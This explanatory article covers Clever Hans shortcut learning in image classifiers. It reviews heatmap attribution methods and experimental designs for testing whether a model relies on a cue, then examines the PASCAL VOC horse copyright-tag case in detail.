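# Clever Hans Shortcuts in Real Datasets: What Attribution Methods Found and How It Was Confirmed

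## What is a Clever Hans shortcut, and how can a heatmap reveal one?

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture on each of a fixed set of labels, such as "horse" or "car". A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores agree with the labels people have given to a collection of pictures. Nothing in the procedure specifies which part of a picture the label refers to. If many of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag in the corner, and hardly any others do, then detecting the tag is a good way to get "horse" right. A classifier can learn to do that instead of recognising horses, or alongside it. Researchers call this a Clever Hans shortcut.

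Clever Hans shortcuts are named after a horse that a Mr. von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a forefoot, even for strangers when von Osten was away. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks that September and found none. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the experiments that settled the matter. The horse tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew which number card Hans was facing, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew, so Hans could not read numbers. In a separate series with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was out of sight, so he was relying on something he saw. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unintentionally bent forward very slightly after posing a problem, which started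 the tapping, and jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the count was right, which stopped it. When Pfungst made these movements on purpose, they determined the answer whatever the question. Asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst stayed bent until 14.

Thousands of spectators tested Hans by asking more questions, but this could not expose the trick because the questioner nearly always knew the answer. The standard test in machine learning has a similar flaw. Engineers usually split a collection at random, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set. A random split puts copyright tags in both parts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners.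 The network did very well on new images made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fitted the original images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and accuracy on similar images could not have shown which one the network used. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the validation data, which engineers use to choose between candidate models, often contain the same correlations, in which case the shortcut passes every check before the model goes into use.

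### Cue, shortcut, reliance

A *cue* is any feature of the input that helps to predict the label in a given dataset. The outline of a horse is a cue for "horse", and in some datasets a copyright tag is too. A cue becomes a *Clever Hans shortcut* when a model has learned to use it even though it is not a valid basis for the task. If no model has learned to use the tag, it is only a flaw in the data. A model *relies* on a cue if changing the cue alone changes the model's output.

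Shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect are names for roughly the same thing, and Delzer and Bender complain that people who write about them mostly cite their own community. The idea isn't limited to photographs, and *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) applies it to recordings of patients' speech. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, probably has the most careful definition. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on one. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) from those that come from how somebody gathered the data. Copyright tags are the second kind, so there is no reason to expect them in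 the next batch of horse photographs.

Three claims about such a tag are easy to confuse. The first is that the tag correlates with the label "horse" in the data, which anyone can check by counting photographs, without a model. The second is that a particular trained model relies on the tag, and checking this requires changing the tag and seeing how the model's score responds. The third is that a heatmap highlights the tag, which describes what one procedure computes for one model on one picture.

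A model doesn't always use a correlation that is present in its data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two models on the same kind of horse photographs. Both models could have exploited the correlation between the tag and horses, but cutting out the tag weakened one model's decision and left the other's virtually unchanged. It is harder to tell whether a highlighted tag means a model relies on it, and the answer depends on how the heatmap was produced.

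### How the heatmaps are made

An *attribution method* scores each part of an input for its contribution to one prediction. A *heatmap* shows those scores as an image over the input. Most of the models in question are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer below and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

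The oldest of the relevant methods uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, which computes a class score by multiplying each pixel by a fixed weight, summing the results and adding a constant. The size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular picture, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map shows their absolute values. It takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives. However, a derivative describes the effect of a small change, such as making a pixel slightly lighter, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a tag, which is a much bigger change. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that, strictly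 speaking, such methods don't explain the prediction at all, only how the function varies around it.

Occlusion is cruder, but in some ways better. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Each point on such a map records how the output responds to a change in the picture, so the map comes close to measuring reliance directly, although a grey square is itself an unusual thing to put in a photograph. Another of their pictures, of a car with text on it, shows why this matters. The strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer responded to the text, but the output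 was most sensitive to covering the wheel. Anyone who had displayed only the strongest feature would have concluded that the decision depended on the text.

Class activation maps take advantage of how certain networks end. A convolutional network applies small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid, its feature map, recording where its pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that pool each of the final grids over all positions and then take a weighted sum. Write $a_k(q)$ for the activation of filter $k$ at position $q$ of its grid, and $v_k$ for the weight of that filter towards the class in question. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

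$$\text{score} = \sum_k v_k \sum_q a_k(q) = \sum_q \Big( \sum_k v_k \, a_k(q) \Big).$$

Swapping the order of the two sums turns the score into a sum over locations. The expression in brackets is the map, so the map's values add up exactly to the class score. The map is also coarse. In two of the three networks that Zhou and colleagues modified, the grid had 14 × 14 cells, which they enlarged to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, but its value depends on a wider area, so a small object in a corner may appear only as a blur.

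Many networks do not end this way. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) replaces the weight of each filter with the average gradient of the class score over that filter's grid, which works for a much larger range of networks without retraining. It then sets negative values to zero. The map is as coarse as before and shows only evidence for a class, not evidence against it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method behind the horse-tag finding. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it. The procedure starts with the output score and hands it back down through the network, each neuron dividing what it has received among the neurons that fed it. In the notation of Lapuschkin and colleagues,

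$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}} R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ already holds, $i$ is a neuron in the layer below, and $z_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributed to $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection. A neuron that supplied 30% of the input to $j$ gets 30% of the relevance of $j$, and it adds up such shares from every neuron it fed. For each $j$ the fractions sum to one, so nothing disappears on the way down. When the procedure reaches the pixels, their relevances still sum to the output:

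$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

This rule, called conservation, makes an LRP heatmap look like a proper breakdown of the score into shares from the horse and the tag.

### When the breakdown is right, and when it isn't

For a simple enough model, a heatmap shows exactly how much the score would drop if an input were deleted. Suppose a model has two inputs, horse and tag, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and its score is 0.2 × horse + 0.8 × tag. A photograph with both gets a score of 1. Because there is only one step to propagate through, LRP gives each input its contribution to the score, which is 0.2 for the horse and 0.8 for the tag. Deleting the tag lowers the score from 1 to 0.2, a drop of 0.8, which is the value the heatmap assigned to the tag.

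The gradient also gives 0.2 and 0.8, but it measures what a tag would add rather than what the tag did add. Its values are therefore the same for every picture, including one with no tag, where LRP would assign the tag zero.

None of this holds once the model is nonlinear. Suppose the score is the larger of the two pieces of evidence instead of their sum, which is how the max-pooling layers in many image networks combine signals. If the horse supplies 0.7 and the tag 0.8, the score is 0.8. Lapuschkin and colleagues handle max-pooling by assigning all the relevance to the strongest input, so the tag gets 0.8, the horse gets nothing, and the heatmap looks like a clear case of Clever Hans. But deleting the tag only lowers the score to 0.7, because the horse then becomes the strongest input.

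The effects of removing features can also add up to more than the score. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 if horse and tag are both present, and 0 otherwise. Deleting either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, but the relevances from a method that obeys the conservation rule must add up to 1. A smarter rule for dividing the relevance would not fix this, because in a nonlinear model the effects of removing features need not add up to the score, while the relevances must.

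Bach and colleagues write that a breakdown satisfying conservation is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful, and they give a counterexample. To illustrate with numbers, suppose one feature contributes +1.2 to a score and another contributes −0.2, for a total of 1. A rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute sizes gives them about 0.86 and 0.14. These shares sum to 1, as required, but the rule presents the second feature's evidence against the label as evidence for it. LRP is a family of such rules, and users pick different ones for different layers. The flat rule, which Lapuschkin and colleagues list, also conserves relevance, even though it gives every input to a neuron an equal share regardless of what it contributed.

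If a heatmap is bright over a copyright tag, that is a good lead. It directs people to a part of the picture that nobody had thought to check, which is very useful in a collection of thousands of images. To find out whether the model relies on the tag, researchers have to remove it or insert it elsewhere.

### The same marker can be a shortcut or the answer

Even when the model does rely on the highlighted region, the heatmap cannot show that anything is wrong. In *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, Filice and Frantz (2019) trained a network to tell whether an X-ray showed a left or a right limb, because up to half of the radiographs at their practice lacked properly encoded information about the side in the image file. The training data covered nine body parts, from ankles to shoulders. They published a map of the regions that mattered for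 one radiograph of a left hand, which the network classified correctly with 99.99% confidence. The map highlighted the small lead marker that technologists place in the picture to show the side.

The network's task was to read the marker, though someone who saw that map without the context could easily mistake it for a shortcut like the horse tag. Filice and Frantz had sorted the images by their markers, even when a marker disagreed with the recorded side, and had put images without a readable marker in a third category, "unknown". One map of one hand is thin evidence about the network in general, but the test results are more convincing. The network labelled 38 of the 46 "unknown" test images as unknown, which is about what one would expect if it depended on the marker. The marker would not be a valid basis for a network that is supposed to find disease in the same image.

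The definition of a shortcut has to mention the task, because a feature can be relevant to one task and spurious for another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of water in the background of bird images, which is spurious when the aim is to sort birds by their own characteristics. If the aim is to sort them by habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution depends on the observer, although people often have clear expectations about it. Everybody agrees that a copyright tag is a shortcut. Judging the background of an animal photograph, or a feature of a medical image that might have some clinical meaning, can take an expert, and experts can disagree.

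### Why these cases appeal to people who test attribution methods

It is hard to show that an attribution method works, because nobody knows what the correct heatmap is for a real network on a real photograph. A heatmap that highlights a horse can look right even if the method just favours large objects with sharp edges, regardless of what the network is doing.

Researchers can test a method for finding shortcuts by planting a cue and training a model on the altered data. This lets them control which cue is present, but a planted cue may behave differently from an accidental one. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares accidental artifacts with backdoors, which are trigger patterns that an attacker adds to training images while also changing their labels. The trigger is the only thing in those images that fits the new label, so the model learns to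 let it override everything else. An accidental artifact nearly always appears with the real object, and its influence is weaker. Anders and colleagues found such artifacts harder to detect, so a method that detects backdoors could still miss a copyright tag.

Natural cases seem to avoid both problems, since the photographs are real, no experimenter arranged the cue, and a person can point to the spot that a good heatmap should highlight. But the first sign that the model relied on the horse tag was itself a heatmap, so anyone who wants to use the tag to grade heatmaps needs other evidence that the model relied on it.

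## What would show that a model really relies on a cue?

A model relies on a cue if changing the cue alone changes the output. This is hard to test with photographs, because removing a tag from a picture means putting something else in its place, and the model may react to the replacement. Researchers have several methods for getting around this problem, but the methods don't all measure the same thing.

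### Taking the cue out

In a removal test, an experimenter deletes or covers the cue and measures the change in the output. Suppose a patch of grass replaces the tag and the score for "horse" falls. The drop shows reliance on the tag only if the patch has no effect of its own.

Patches used to hide parts of an image often affect the model's prediction themselves. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out small squares in photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers started with the squares that mattered least. When they removed squares at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the image was gone, the predicted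 classes were mostly unrelated to its contents. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that filling the holes with grey instead of black helps somewhat. But in the same experiments, removing random squares hurt accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first, so the shape of the hole probably matters as well as its colour.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process an image as a set of separate patches, and an experimenter can leave some out. Jain and colleagues found that such a model kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing. They could reduce the problem in a convolutional network by retraining it on images with holes, but the experimenter is then testing a different network from the one under suspicion. An easier precaution is to cover an equally large region elsewhere in the same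 way and compare the two effects. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) insists on such placebo edits, made with the same operation as the real edit (for example, swapping one background for another of the same type), because almost any large edit will move a score that starts out extreme.

The edit also has to leave the valid evidence intact. If a ruler overlaps a skin lesion, covering the ruler also covers some of the lesion, and a drop in the score could come from either. The same problem arises with audio. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which covers programs that detect fake speech, treats edits to the non-speech parts of a recording as clean evidence. Filtering out some frequencies is more ambiguous, since the filter may also hide real signs of fakery.

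A patch that covers a cue can still reveal the label by its position. Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, wanted a network to tell left knees from right ones by their anatomy, but it could have read the side markers on the radiographs instead. Covering the markers with black rectangles would not have solved this. Radiographers put right markers on the right side of the knee and left markers on the left, so the network could have used the rectangles' positions. Painting over the markers invisibly was difficult because some lay close to the knee or inside its outline. The researchers therefore cropped every training image to an area without a marker.

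Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, put this kind of leak into a formula. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels are covered) and $x'$ the picture after covering. $I(x';C)$ is the mutual information between picture and class, meaning how much the picture reveals about the class. It splits up as

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

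The first term on the right is the information the pixels provide about the label once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask provides by itself, and the third is what the mask would still add once the covered picture is known. With black rectangles, the third term is zero because the mask is visible in the picture, so nothing offsets the second term. If left and right knees are equally common and the rectangle is always on the marker's side, the second term is one bit, which is enough to determine the label. A network trained on these images could therefore be right every time without using the knee.

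### Putting the cue in

An insertion test goes the other way: the experimenter adds the cue to pictures that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a number, the spurious score, which they used to make sure that their models relied on a planted cue before they tested any explanations. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model predicts for input $x$, $j$ for the class that the cue goes with, and $x + c$ for the same input with the cue $c$ added. Then

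$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

The score is the share of inputs that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added, counting only inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not already assign to that class. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of their cues, and "normal" if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

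In an invented example, someone pastes the tag into 200 photographs that lack it, none of which the model originally called "horse". The model now calls 120 of them "horse", so the spurious score is 120/200 = 0.60. Any foreign object in that corner might have confused the model, so they also paste a random patch of the same size into the same 200 photographs. This flips 8 of them to "horse", or 0.04. The difference, 0.56, is the evidence that the model relies on the tag. This model would be neither "spurious" nor "normal" by the cut-offs above, although a difference that large would be hard to explain without the tag.

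The score counts only changes of label. If a tag on a photograph of a car raises the model's probability for "horse" from 5% to 45% but "car" remains the top label, the tag adds nothing to the score, so it is worth recording the change in probability as well.

It also matters which label changes an experimenter counts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they put a similar watermark on every image in ImageNet's validation set, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Much of that 26.7-point drop probably came from having writing across the picture, because the average probability the network assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.56 points. That rise is better evidence of a carton shortcut than the total drop. So is the network's 40-point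 gain in accuracy on the validation set's real cartons, none of which originally had a watermark, when one was added.

### Why removal and insertion can disagree

Take again the model whose score for "horse" is the larger of the two pieces of evidence,

$$f = \max(\text{horse}, \text{tag}),$$

where each input is now simply 1 if present and 0 if absent. Removing the tag from a photograph with both leaves the score at 1, so the removal test finds nothing. Adding the tag to a photograph of a car raises the score from 0 to 1. Neither test has gone wrong. Removal measures what the tag does in pictures that also contain a horse, and insertion measures what it does in pictures that don't. For a model that needs both the horse and the tag, the results swap: removal destroys the score, while adding the tag to a car does nothing.

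A cue can have a large effect on some images and almost none on others. Li and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. In a version trained on 400 million images from the web, adding the watermark raised the probability of "carton" by an average of just 0.03 percentage points across all validation images, but by almost 14 points on images of cartons. Apparently the watermark matters when a picture already looks like a box and has very little effect otherwise. Inserting it only into pictures of goldfish would therefore have missed the model's reliance on it.

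Alavi shows that two shortcuts can together outweigh the valid features even when changing either one alone leaves every prediction the same. Suppose a model adds up points: 3 for the shape of a horse, 4 for a pasture in the background and 2 for a tag. It subtracts the points for any missing feature and answers "horse" if the total is above zero. A horse in a pasture with a tag scores 9. Removing only the pasture gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and removing only the tag gives 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, so the answer is "horse" both times. Removing both gives 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, and the answer changes. Anyone who edited one cue at a time and checked only the label would wrongly conclude that the model recognises horses. Checking the totals would reveal its reliance on the pasture, since removing the pasture lowers the total by 8.

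### Two photographs of the same thing

The cleanest way to test a cue without editing images is to photograph the same object with and without it, as dermatologists can do by photographing a mole before and after drawing on the surrounding skin. Neither picture then contains an edited patch that the model could react to. The two pictures may still differ in lighting or framing, but an experimenter can estimate how much that matters by taking two photographs without the cue. The bigger limitation is that the method requires new photographs of the same objects, so it can't be used on an old dataset such as the horse pictures with copyright tags.

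Image generators could allow the same comparison on existing pictures, but they learn from data with the same correlations. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained one on chest X-rays and wanted to erase pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so the two often appear together. A generator used to remove the pneumothorax might also remove the drain, which would ruin the comparison. Restricting the edit to a marked area often left visible seams at the border. *RadEdit* therefore uses two masks, one for the region that must change and one for the region that must stay the same, and lets the generator adjust the rest of the picture to fit.

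This method removed the disease and kept the drain, the reverse of a removal test. A classifier that still predicted pneumothorax must have relied on something other than the disease, and the drain was the obvious candidate.

### Hiding everything except the cue

An experimenter can also cover the valid evidence and see how well the model does with what remains. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) did this for five conditions in PadChest, a public dataset of chest X-rays. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. For all five conditions, models trained on whole X-rays had a higher AUC on images with the lungs cut out than on images showing only the lungs.

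The researchers also trained new models on the masked images. If a model trained on images without lungs can still detect disease, the surroundings contain information about the label, but a model trained on whole images may not use that information. Testing the whole-image model on masked images measures reliance more directly, but these images are unlike anything it saw in training. An X-ray showing only the lungs is mostly black, so missingness bias could explain some of the poor performance on those images.

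Hiding the lungs doesn't necessarily hide all the valid evidence. Cutting along the outline of the lungs leaves their shape visible, which is why Sourget and colleagues also cut out whole rectangles. It also leaves the heart, which doctors examine for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. To find out how much legitimate evidence was left, they gave images without lungs to a radiology resident, who found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart. The models were therefore using something that the resident could not use, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

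A mask can itself become a cue. In a second experiment, Sourget and colleagues trained a model to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina masked to show only the optic disc. When they slightly enlarged the visible area for only one group, healthy or diseased, the model reached an AUC of 1.0.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoided masks by searching for real photographs that show the cue without the object. If a classifier labels a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in it, the feeder alone was enough to produce that label. However, they found the photographs with their own detection method, so the error rate on them doesn't measure how often the model would mislabel bird feeders in general. As the max example shows, the feeder can also be sufficient when there is no hummingbird without being decisive when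 there is one.

### Comparing images that happen to have the cue with images that don't

Subgroup comparisons don't require editing images. Researchers sort the test images by whether the cue is present and measure performance on each group. The best-known example is the chest drain, from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019). According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a network in that study had an AUC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The second figure matters more to patients, because those with a drain are already being treated.

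This is a weakness in the network whatever the cause, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on drains. Drains weren't assigned at random, and patients who get one may well have a larger pneumothorax, which would be easier to see with or without a drain in the image.

Comparing cases of similar size helps show whether a model relies on a cue. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) looked only at small pneumothoraces. Most of the models classified images with a chest tube well. On images without one, every model did no better than guessing when the researchers trained only a final layer on top of it. The models outlined the pneumothorax about equally poorly in both groups. If the condition had been easier to see in patients with tubes, the outlines should have been better there too. This makes the tube a much more likely explanation for the gap in classification,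 though the two groups could still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

### Retraining without the correlation

Another option is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, retrain, and compare. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) did this for a gap in model performance on pneumothorax between male and female patients. The gap was statistically significant when chest drains followed their natural distribution, but not after the researchers balanced the training and test data by drain. This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, although a nonsignificant difference need not be zero.

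Retraining shows how the data shape a model. It is less direct evidence about the original model, since the new one may differ in other respects. The simplest version removes every image that contains the cue, but as Anders and colleagues point out, this also removes any valid features in those images. A drop in accuracy may therefore only mean that the new model had less to learn from.

The new model may also have switched to another shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that the usual checks after such a repair cover only shortcuts that were already known. Li and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on others. According to Alavi's analysis, a model can also do worse on some images even if the remaining cues gain no weight. In the model with votes, a horse on a city street with a tag gets 3 − 4 + 2 = 1,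 which is correct. Once trained to ignore the tag, the model gives the same picture 3 − 4 = −1 and gets it wrong, because the tag had been making up for the missing pasture.

A repaired model may also retain the shortcut in a dormant form. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) examined models after attempts to remove a shortcut with several unlearning methods. Some of the models made fewer of the mistakes that the shortcut causes, but simple classifiers could generally still detect the cue from the models' internal features. By the definition of reliance, this is harmless as long as those features don't affect the output, but it may not stay harmless after further training.

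### Testing on data from somewhere else

An external test measures the model's performance on data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital. If the model relies on a quirk of the original source, its performance should fall, but it can also fall for many other reasons. Pérez-García and colleagues list differences in scanners and imaging protocols, in disease severity and accompanying conditions, and in patients' age, sex and other characteristics.

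A fall in performance on external data shows that something failed to transfer, but doesn't identify the cause. Sourget and colleagues tested their models on whole X-rays from a second dataset. They expected the models trained on images without lungs to do badly, since shortcuts tend to be specific to a dataset. They mostly did, but so did the models trained only on lungs. For fluid around the lungs, the lungs-only models had an AUC of 0.53, below the 0.63 of the models trained on everything but the lungs. Neither kind had been trained on whole images, which may explain some of the poor performance. Researchers can narrow down the cause by deliberately varying how common a disease is in each hospital's data, as some have with chest X-rays.

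A model that passes an external test may still rely on the cue, because the new source may contain it too. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION as well, a web collection used to train versions of CLIP, so a model using the shortcut could easily score well on a test set gathered from the web.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
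| Removal | The cue affects the output in pictures that also contain the object | The model may react to the patch, or read the answer from its position; other evidence can hide the effect |
| Insertion | The cue pushes other pictures towards its class | Any foreign object may disturb the model, so it needs a control patch |
| Paired photographs | The effect of the cue on the same object, without editing | Somebody has to take both pictures; generated pairs may change more than the cue |
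| Masking all but the cue | What remains is enough for a prediction | Masked images look unnatural, and valid evidence may survive |
| Subgroup comparison | Performance is worse where the cue is absent | The groups may differ in other ways, such as severity |
| Retraining without the correlation | How much the correlation in the data shaped the results | It produces a different model, which may use another shortcut |
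| External test | Something the model learned does not transfer | It does not identify the cue, and the new data may share it |

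## How was the copyright tag on PASCAL VOC horse images found, and which model relied on it?

PASCAL VOC is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years as a benchmark for image classifiers. The 2007 edition has 9,963 pictures and 20 classes, including horses, boats, cars and sofas, and one picture can belong to several classes. About 20% of the horse pictures, all from the same horse-themed website, have a copyright tag along the bottom edge or in the lower left corner. An attentive person could have spotted the tag, but the benchmark's makers missed it, and people rarely search thousands of pictures of familiar objects for small print.

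Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues came across the tag while measuring how much image classifiers use an object's surroundings, which had been a matter of speculation since the PASCAL VOC competitions. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016) compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier and found that the older one relied on the tag. Their 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors gives a fuller account and the best evidence.

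### A Fisher vector classifier and a deep network

The older model is a Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network. It first converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to at most 480 pixels on the longer side. It then computes a SIFT descriptor for each of tens of thousands of small, overlapping patches. Each descriptor is a list of 128 numbers that summarises the directions of the edges in the patch, and the model compresses this list to 80 numbers.

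The next step uses a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that represents the descriptors from all the training pictures as a blend of 256 overlapping clusters. For each cluster, the classifier records how strongly the picture's descriptors belong to it and how their average and spread differ from the cluster's own. This gives 1 + 80 + 80 = 161 numbers per cluster, and the full list of 161 × 256 = 41,216 numbers is called the Fisher vector.

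The classifier computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quadrants), because a single vector for the whole picture would contain no information about where anything is. It joins the eight vectors into a spatial pyramid of 8 × 41,216 = 329,728 numbers per picture. Each class has its own linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers and predicts that the class is present if the sum is above zero.

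The deep network was a standard convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a new final layer with 20 outputs and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, whereas the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition. They also gave the network smaller pictures, with a longer side of 256 pixels.

### Nearly the same score on horses

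Models on this benchmark are scored by average precision. For horses, the test pictures are ranked by their "horse" score, and at each picture that does show a horse, one calculates the share of pictures up to and including that one that show horses. Average precision is roughly the mean of these shares, so a model that ranks every horse picture above all the others gets 100%.

Over all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier averaged 59.99% and the deep network 72.12%. (A caption in the 2016 paper gives the first figure as 55.99%, but this must be a misprint, because the scores for the individual classes average 59.99%.) On horses, the two models scored 80.45% and 81.60%, so anyone who had only these scores would have thought them about equally good at detecting horses.

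The difference did not show in the scores because the tag is as common in the test set as in the training set, so recognising it raised the score as much as recognising a horse.

In hindsight, the table of scores contains a hint that something about the horse pictures made them unusually easy for the older model, the Fisher vector classifier. It scored 80% on horses but averaged only 49% on the other five animals (birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep). The deep network's scores were much closer together, at 82% on horses and an average of 75% on the other five.

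To reach an average precision of 80%, the classifier must also have used other evidence to recognize the horses without tags. If one test picture in twenty showed a horse, a detector that responded only to the tag would rank the tagged fifth of the horse pictures first and everything else in random order, for an average precision of about 27%.

### What the heatmaps pointed to

Lapuschkin and colleagues had to adapt layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to draw heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier. Bach and colleagues had developed an earlier version for related classifiers, but they assumed that the contributions passed from one step to the next were mostly non-negative, which isn't true of Fisher vectors. The new version passes the support vector machine's score back to the entries of the Fisher vector, then to the descriptors, and finally to the pixels. The last step gives every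 pixel in a descriptor's patch an equal share, so the maps are blurry.

They also gave up exact conservation. Positive and negative contributions to an entry of the Fisher vector can nearly cancel out, and dividing by a sum close to zero would make trivial contributions look enormous. They therefore added a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j,$$

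where $z_j$ is the sum of all the contributions to entry $j$. If $z_j$ is 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the shares add up to only 4/5, and a fifth of the relevance disappears. The heatmap that exposed the tag was therefore not a strict breakdown of the score.

Before using these heatmaps, the researchers checked whether the maps were related to the model's behaviour. They replaced descriptors with random ones drawn from the Gaussian mixture, starting with those the heatmap rated most relevant. The score fell faster than when they replaced descriptors in random order. Replacing descriptors instead of pixels avoids strange-looking patches in the picture. However, a random order is easy to beat, and the test covered the heatmaps in general, not the tag in particular.

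They then looked at classes on which the two models had similar scores. For one photograph of a horse, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap put almost all the relevance in the lower left corner, and when the researchers looked closely there, they found the copyright tag. To see whether the same thing happened in other pictures, they averaged the heatmaps over a random sample of 47 to 177 pictures from each class. The average for horses was also bright in the lower left corner.

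### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

In their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images and found evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner of the heatmap also disappeared, while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. They also put a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but it detected one after they added the tag.

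The deep network's prediction and heatmap for the same horse photograph did not change when the tag was removed. This is also a partial control for the editing, since a badly retouched corner might have changed the deep network's output too. The control is only partial because the older model may be more sensitive to such flaws.

These effects are large, and removing and inserting the tag gave consistent results. But Lapuschkin and colleagues show the removal on just a couple of horse photographs and the insertion on a single car. They don't report how often, across the dataset, removing the tag makes the classifier miss a horse, or how often adding it to other pictures makes the classifier label them "horse". They also report no control with different text inserted in the same corner. The meadow alone didn't produce "horse", but it may have contributed, and the tag might not have been enough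 on a picture of a car in a garage.

Each class has its own detector, so the car detector may still detect the car when the tag sets off the horse detector. Lapuschkin and colleagues write in the main text that the prediction changes from "car" to "horse", but their appendix describes the result more narrowly, as a false detection of a horse. The car was used only in the insertion test, and the task was never to tell horses from cars.

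The evidence that this classifier relied on the tag is good. How often the tag decided the answer is unknown, but it can't have done so for the four-fifths of horse pictures without a tag.

### Why one model and not the other?

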